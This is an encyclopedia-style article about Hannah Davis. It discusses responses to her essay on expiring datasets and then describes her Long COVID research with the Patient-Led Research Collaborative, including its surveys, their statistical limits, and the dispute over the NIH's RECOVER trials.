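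Deleting the data can even make matters worse. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, many of whom did not know they were in it. Crawford and Paglen welcomed the gain in privacy but noted that people had already downloaded such collections many times. Without the originals, it is harder for outsiders to trace the source of faults in systems already in use.

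Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) propose a more careful way to retire data in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*. They found several datasets that continued to circulate after their creators had withdrawn them. Under their framework, whoever withdraws a dataset should consider the risks, soften the impact on users, set a timeline and allow appeals. The framework also covers what happens to the data afterwards, with publishers checking for withdrawn datasets and a central archive keeping a record of them. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) confirms that withdrawn datasets still turn up in peer-reviewed papers, so a date printed on a dataset would probably achieve little without checks like these.

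It is also hard to choose an expiry date for a dataset. One reader who replied to *On subjective data, why datasets should expire, & data sabotage* gave the example of the Brown Corpus, about a million words of English published in the United States in 1961, which researchers relied on for years because it was easy to get. It is a poor guide to how Americans write now, and its writers were overwhelmingly white. But it is as useful as ever to a historian studying the English of 1961, so an expiry date would have to apply to a particular use of the data.

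*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) deals with this by asking dataset makers to name the conditions that would make their labels outdated, such as new slang, a change in the law or a revised medical standard, which is more precise than giving a date. *Data Cards* (2022) is similar to Davis's idea taken literally. It is a documentation template with spaces for how long users may keep a dataset and when they should delete it.

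Documentation was the main alternative when Davis wrote. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) had already proposed that creators record why and when they made a dataset and what it contains. Another MetaFilter reader wanted a history of modifications, and San Joaquin and colleagues recommend numbered versions, so that a score always refers to a known set of questions. Numbered versions also make it possible to fix only the faulty parts of a dataset. In MMLU, a widely used benchmark, researchers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked but in only about 6.5% of questions overall, so throwing out the whole test would be wasteful.

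Revising a dataset does not always fix its problems. ImageNet's maintainers revised its person categories after the criticism, but in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) still found duplicates, erroneous images and dehumanising content when they examined its past and present versions.

The best argument for an expiry date is that all of these alternatives depend on somebody choosing to act. San Joaquin and colleagues observe that AI companies have little incentive to retire tests on which their models do well, and that some makers have abandoned their benchmarks. With an expiry date, anyone who wants to keep using the data has to give a reason. A compulsory review, with the old version archived for study, would keep that advantage and avoid most of the drawbacks. This is more modest than Davis's proposal, but it meets her main objection, which is to data that stays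 in use simply because it exists.

### Reception

The essay spread quickly outside academic machine learning. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, quoted it on 9 March 2020, three days before the MetaFilter post. In April, TechCentral.ie used it to argue that people should check and correct models before and after training. That reading was sympathetic, but it weakened the essay's claim that all data has an outlook built into it by treating the issue as bias for humans to fix.

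Librarians and humanities scholars needed that translation less. A 2025 summer course at Cornell University included the essay in its readings, with a note that the idea applies just as well to metadata schemas, the sets of fields cataloguers use to describe their collections.

Others have used similar phrases. *Datasets Have Worldviews*, an explainer from Google's PAIR research group, shows several sets of "ground truth" labels for one picture and asks readers whose worldview each reflects. Wee and Baker (2025) make a similar point about the choices involved in turning something into data in *Every dataset has a perspective*, a zine from the DAIR Institute, an AI research organisation. The resemblance to Davis's title is not enough to show that either work drew on hers, because Crawford and Paglen were already writing about ImageNet's "worldview" the week she gave her talk.

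## How did she become a Long COVID researcher, and what has that work found?

Davis caught COVID-19 in New York in March 2020. She told Congress in *Testimony before the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis* (2022) that her first symptom was being unable to read a text message. More than two years later she had not recovered or been able to return to machine learning.

### From a support group to a survey

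Davis told Topol in 2023 that she had expected to recover within two weeks. After about three weeks, she read a New York Times op-ed by Fiona Lowenstein, who had been hospitalized with COVID-19 and was recovering slowly. Lowenstein had started the Body Politic COVID-19 Support Group on Slack, and POZ, an HIV magazine, put its membership at more than 4,000 that May. Davis joined and found many other young people with mild cases and the same cognitive problems.

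Some members began collecting data, at first just to learn which problems were common. Body Politic's *COVID-19 Support Group Survey Results* describes them as volunteers, most of them researchers in fields such as neuroscience, public policy and design. They became the Patient-Led Research Collaborative (PLRC). Some profiles date the group to 2021, but Patient-Led Research Collaborative (2022) gives April 2020, the month its first survey opened. Davis founded it with Gina Assaf, Lisa McCorkell, Hannah Wei and Athena Akrami, and brought experience in programming and data analysis. They did not know each other beforehand, and Davis first met any of her colleagues in person in September 2022.

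Assaf, Davis and McCorkell reported the first results on 11 May 2020 in *What Does COVID-19 Recovery Actually Look Like?* The survey ran from 21 April to 2 May and drew 640 responses, three-quarters of them through Body Politic. It was aimed at people who had been ill for more than two weeks and asked about 62 symptoms week by week. Davis wrote the code for the symptom graphs.

Of the respondents, 90.6% had not recovered and had been ill for 40 days on average. The 60 who had recovered took 27 days on average. In most weeks, brain fog or trouble concentrating was more common than a cough, though the official US symptom list did not include it at the time.

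Almost half the respondents had never had a test, and slightly more of the others had tested negative than positive. The two tested groups differed in only two symptoms, loss of smell and loss of taste. Those who tested positive had taken the test around day 10 of their illness, and those who tested negative around day 16. Assaf and colleagues concluded that late tests were probably missing infections, so they kept everyone in the analysis.

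The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the World Health Organization then asked for the data. Davis told Topol that this was when the group realised it needed to publish a formal paper.

### Seven months of symptoms

*Characterizing long COVID in an international cohort* (Davis, Assaf and colleagues, 2021) appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in the journal *eClinicalMedicine* in July 2021. It reports on a much longer survey, which the team ran from September to November 2020. The survey had 257 questions, was available in nine languages and took a median of 69 minutes, so respondents could save their answers and return within 30 days. The team recruited them through support groups, email and social media.

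They downloaded 7,285 responses and removed 2,367 unfinished ones, along with duplicates and responses from people who had been ill for 28 days or less or had fallen ill after May 2020. That left 3,762 adults in 56 countries, about three-quarters of them in the United States or Britain. Only 8.4% had stayed in hospital.

The survey covered 203 symptoms, and the average respondent had experienced 56 of them. Among people who had been ill for at least six months, 80% still had fatigue, 73% had post-exertional malaise (a worsening of symptoms after physical or mental effort) and 58% had cognitive dysfunction. Across the whole sample, 45% needed to work fewer hours than before and another 22% were not working because of their health.

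Only 257 people, or 6.8%, said they had recovered. The rest were still ill when they answered, so nobody knew how long their illness would last. Davis and colleagues handled this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics. It gives the probability $S(t)$ that symptoms last longer than $t$ days:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of people who recovered on day $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number known to have been ill until then. Someone who was still ill when they answered on day 150 is counted in $n_i$ only up to that day. By this method, the probability of symptoms lasting beyond 35 weeks was 91.8%.

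### What a support-group sample can show

The 91.8% applies only to people who answered this survey, and people who get better have less reason to stay in a support group or spend an hour on a questionnaire. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients recover, and that one in five of those still ill answers the survey but only one in fifty of the recovered does. The respondents would be 100 ill people and 10 recovered ones, so 91% of the sample would be unrecovered even though the true figure was 50%. The Kaplan–Meier method accounts for illnesses that are still going on, but it can't correct for differences in who takes part.

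Davis and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that the sample favours active members of support groups, that recovered people had little incentive to respond, and that respondents may have misremembered symptoms from months earlier. They also point out that 85% of respondents were white, 79% were women, and many had higher incomes. They ask readers to be cautious about extending the results to all patients.

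Davis and her colleagues more firmly defend including people without a positive test. Of the respondents, 1,020 had tested positive, and the other 2,742 had tested negative or had not been tested. The researchers say the two groups had very similar symptoms over time, and that leaving out the unconfirmed cases would not change the results. Those who tested negative on a diagnostic test had typically waited 43 days for it, compared with 6 days for those who tested positive.

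This defence is reasonable but not conclusive, because both groups came from the same communities and had joined because of similar symptoms, so some resemblance was likely whatever the cause. Loss of smell, a fairly distinctive sign of COVID-19, affected 61% of those who tested positive and 22% of those who tested negative, so some of the second group may never have had the virus. But clinics short of tests often gave them to people with typical symptoms such as loss of smell, which would produce the same gap even if everyone had been infected.

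The survey also lacked an uninfected comparison group. Many of the 203 symptoms, such as insomnia and headaches, are common without COVID-19, so the survey alone cannot show which cases the virus caused. In *Post-infection symptoms up to 24 months after COVID-19*, a 2025 Berlin study with an uninfected comparison group, 36.1% of infected participants reported symptoms compatible with Long COVID six months after their test, but so did 12.3% of uninfected participants. The survey is much better evidence of how varied and disabling the illness could be, at a time when public discussion was mostly about severe respiratory cases.

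### The figure of 65 million

In January 2023, *Nature Reviews Microbiology* published *Long COVID*, a review by Davis, McCorkell, Topol and the researcher Julia Moore Vogel. Topol called Davis its main driver and said it had 900,000 downloads within months.

The review covers possible causes, including virus that persists in the body, a disturbed immune system, tiny blood clots and faulty signalling in the nervous system. It also stresses the overlap with myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), a disabling illness that often follows an infection. By its estimate, around half of people with Long COVID meet the criteria for ME/CFS. It found no effective treatment that had been validated.

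Its most quoted figure is that at least 65 million people have Long COVID, which is 10% of the 651 million documented COVID cases. Davis and her colleagues call the 10% conservative and expect the true number of people to be much higher, because many infections were never documented. The CDC estimated that a quarter of US cases up to September 2021 were reported. If that were true worldwide, the same 10% would give about 260 million people, though those with undocumented infections may have a different risk of Long COVID.

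Other problems make the estimate too high. The total counts a person infected twice as two cases, and the calculation assumes that everyone who ever developed Long COVID still has it. In Undark's *Looking for Long Covid* (2024), several experts said that most people recover and that rates should fall as immunity spreads. So 65 million is a useful indication of scale, but the calculation doesn't support saying "at least" 65 million.

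### Diagnoses missing from health records

Health records cover millions of people who never joined a support group, but Davis told Topol that they have a bias of their own. Many doctors cannot recognise ME/CFS or dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate. If a doctor misses one of these conditions, the diagnosis never enters the record, and a study of those records counts the patient as not having it. Researchers therefore can't use the records to work out what share of Long COVID patients have each condition. The same problem worried her in machine-learning data, where people treat a faulty label as the truth.

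*Long COVID Persistence and Surveillance Gaps Across 58 US Hospitals* (Tian, 2026) offers some support. A study that relied only on the official diagnosis code for conditions after COVID-19 would find fewer than 7% of patients with Long COVID. That percentage depends on how the researchers decide who has Long COVID. They used an algorithm that looks for new conditions that appear after an infection and can't be explained by the patient's history. The algorithm can find patients who never received the code, but it can't detect symptoms that nobody recorded.

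Davis's testimony describes a related error. If researchers use negative tests to choose a healthy comparison group, some people with Long COVID end up in it, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

RECOVER, the US government's Long COVID research programme, has used health records heavily. It defends this by pointing to their scale, with data from more than 60 million patients. In 2025, Mandel and other RECOVER researchers discussed the opportunities and challenges of such data. Davis's own review also takes several of its figures on heart disease, kidney damage and diabetes from studies of US veterans' health records. Undark reports that other experts dispute such studies. Missed diagnoses would make the studies underestimate harm, but they could overestimate it if infected people simply saw doctors more often than the comparison group.

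### Congress and the research fund

Davis testified before the House subcommittee on 19 July 2022. She cited a Census Bureau estimate that 7.5% of US adults had Long COVID symptoms lasting at least three months, and said that by every definition her own case had been mild. She asked for a public information campaign, and for better ventilation and data-driven mask mandates to reduce infections. She also wanted paid leave for people with acute COVID-19, faster and more generous disability benefits, and direct financial help for patients who could not cover their living costs. She asked Congress to fund existing experts on post-viral illness, let them lead the research, and speed up treatment trials.

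She warned that Long COVID would "destroy our economy" unless the government acted. Her evidence showed that people were losing work and income, but not that the economy would collapse. The case for disability reform doesn't depend on a collapse. That September, TIME included her in TIME100 Next, its list of emerging leaders, and Senator Tim Kaine wrote her entry.

By then the PLRC also had $5 million to give to biomedical research through its Patient-Led Research Fund, in which patients decide which projects receive the money. *Live blog* (2025), from The Sick Times, a news site about Long COVID, reports that the fund was still supporting studies that year. The PLRC was also publishing a journal of patients' hypotheses and running a registry to connect patients with studies. Davis was due to speak at its July webinar on new findings and patient engagement.

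### The dispute over RECOVER

The fund is far smaller than RECOVER, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme built with $1.2 billion that Congress provided in 2020. MuckRock's *The NIH has poured $1 billion into long Covid research* reported in April 2023 that RECOVER had not yet enrolled anyone in a treatment trial. The NIH replied that a large shared programme would let it compare data across patient groups and test several treatments at many sites.

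Davis has advised RECOVER as a patient representative. She complained to Topol mainly that the NIH had not put experts on post-viral illness in charge, so patients had to teach the researchers about it. She said the programme had about 57 patient representatives, who were spread across committees and barely in contact with each other. She also opposed a planned exercise trial because exertion can do lasting harm to people with post-exertional malaise, and argued that none of the trials should test behavioural or lifestyle measures.

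Documents that journalists obtained under the Freedom of Information Act support her point about expertise. MuckRock's *They bungled it* (2024) reports that dozens of scientists at two of the lead institutions described their most relevant research when they applied, and none mentioned ME/CFS or similar illnesses. The NIH said it had chosen teams for their expertise and the merit of their proposals, and that specialists in such illnesses had helped to design the programme. MuckRock found only two of the specialists named in RECOVER's listed leadership. The PLRC had complained in a 2021 letter about the treatment of patient representatives, and the NIH responded that patient engagement "was still forming" at the time. The NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, said she understood the frustration but thought the pace had been necessary for the trials to give accurate results.

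RECOVER redesigned the exercise trial and now says its exercise programme will exclude people with post-exertional malaise. In all, RECOVER enrolled about 3,100 adults to test 13 possible treatments.

The Sick Times' *RECOVER's first round of clinical trials are failing* (2026) reports that the antiviral Paxlovid, the heart drug ivabradine and a set of treatments for cognitive symptoms, including computer exercises, all failed to improve symptoms significantly more than the controls. Davis called the first round "sub par". She had sat on the committee for the cognitive trial and described that work as one of her worst experiences of patient engagement, partly because a leading investigator had not known what cognitive post-exertional malaise was.

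David Knopman, one of that trial's principal investigators, agreed that patient representatives had asked for more drug trials. But he said the evidence for the drugs they proposed was "either nonexistent or underwhelming", and that his team had chosen the most promising rehabilitation options.

The results don't clearly favour either of them. The cognitive treatments failed, as Davis had expected, but so did two drugs that patients had wanted RECOVER to test. In 2023 she told Topol that Paxlovid needed trials and that she was excited about ivabradine. Preliminary results suggest that ivabradine helped when participants combined it with lifestyle measures, the kind of intervention she had wanted to keep out. But those results include no data on post-exertional malaise, so they can't show whether the measures caused the harm she feared. She still thinks ivabradine helps some patients and hopes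 the full results will identify them. The Paxlovid investigators haven't released their analysis of viral traces in participants' blood, which might show whether some patients responded.

The next phase, RECOVER-TLC, began in 2024. It has received more than 500 treatment ideas from the Long COVID community, according to RECOVER's *Clinical Trials*, and has published draft trial plans for comment. In The Sick Times' *RECOVER-TLC announces new Long COVID clinical trials* (2025), Charlie McCone of the PLRC gave the first round a D and the new plans a B-minus. In 2026, Davis called the new trials "a dramatic improvement" but found many of them very conservative.

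### Recent work at the collaborative

Davis is a co-lead of the Patient-Led Research Collaborative (PLRC), according to its *Newsletter-July 2026* (2026). The newsletter also announces a paper on outcome measures for Long COVID trials. RECOVER had problems with such measures in its cognitive trial, where the main questionnaire was designed for people with dementia and nobody had validated it for Long COVID before the trial. In another paper, PLRC argues that journals should routinely have patients review manuscripts about the illness. PLRC members still work with RECOVER and co-wrote a study of heart and lung fitness in 1,475 of its participants.

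The newsletter's main research result is that the way Long COVID patients are divided into types can depend on the algorithm used. The PLRC team took data on 162 symptoms from more than 6,000 people and had three machine-learning algorithms sort the same patients into groups. Each produced groups that looked medically plausible, but the groups did not match. The team advises researchers not to treat such groups as biological types, or use them to decide who can join a trial, without checking that other methods find them too. In its 2021 paper, the PLRC had used a similar technique to group symptoms by how they changed over time, and had chosen the number of groups, three, by hand.
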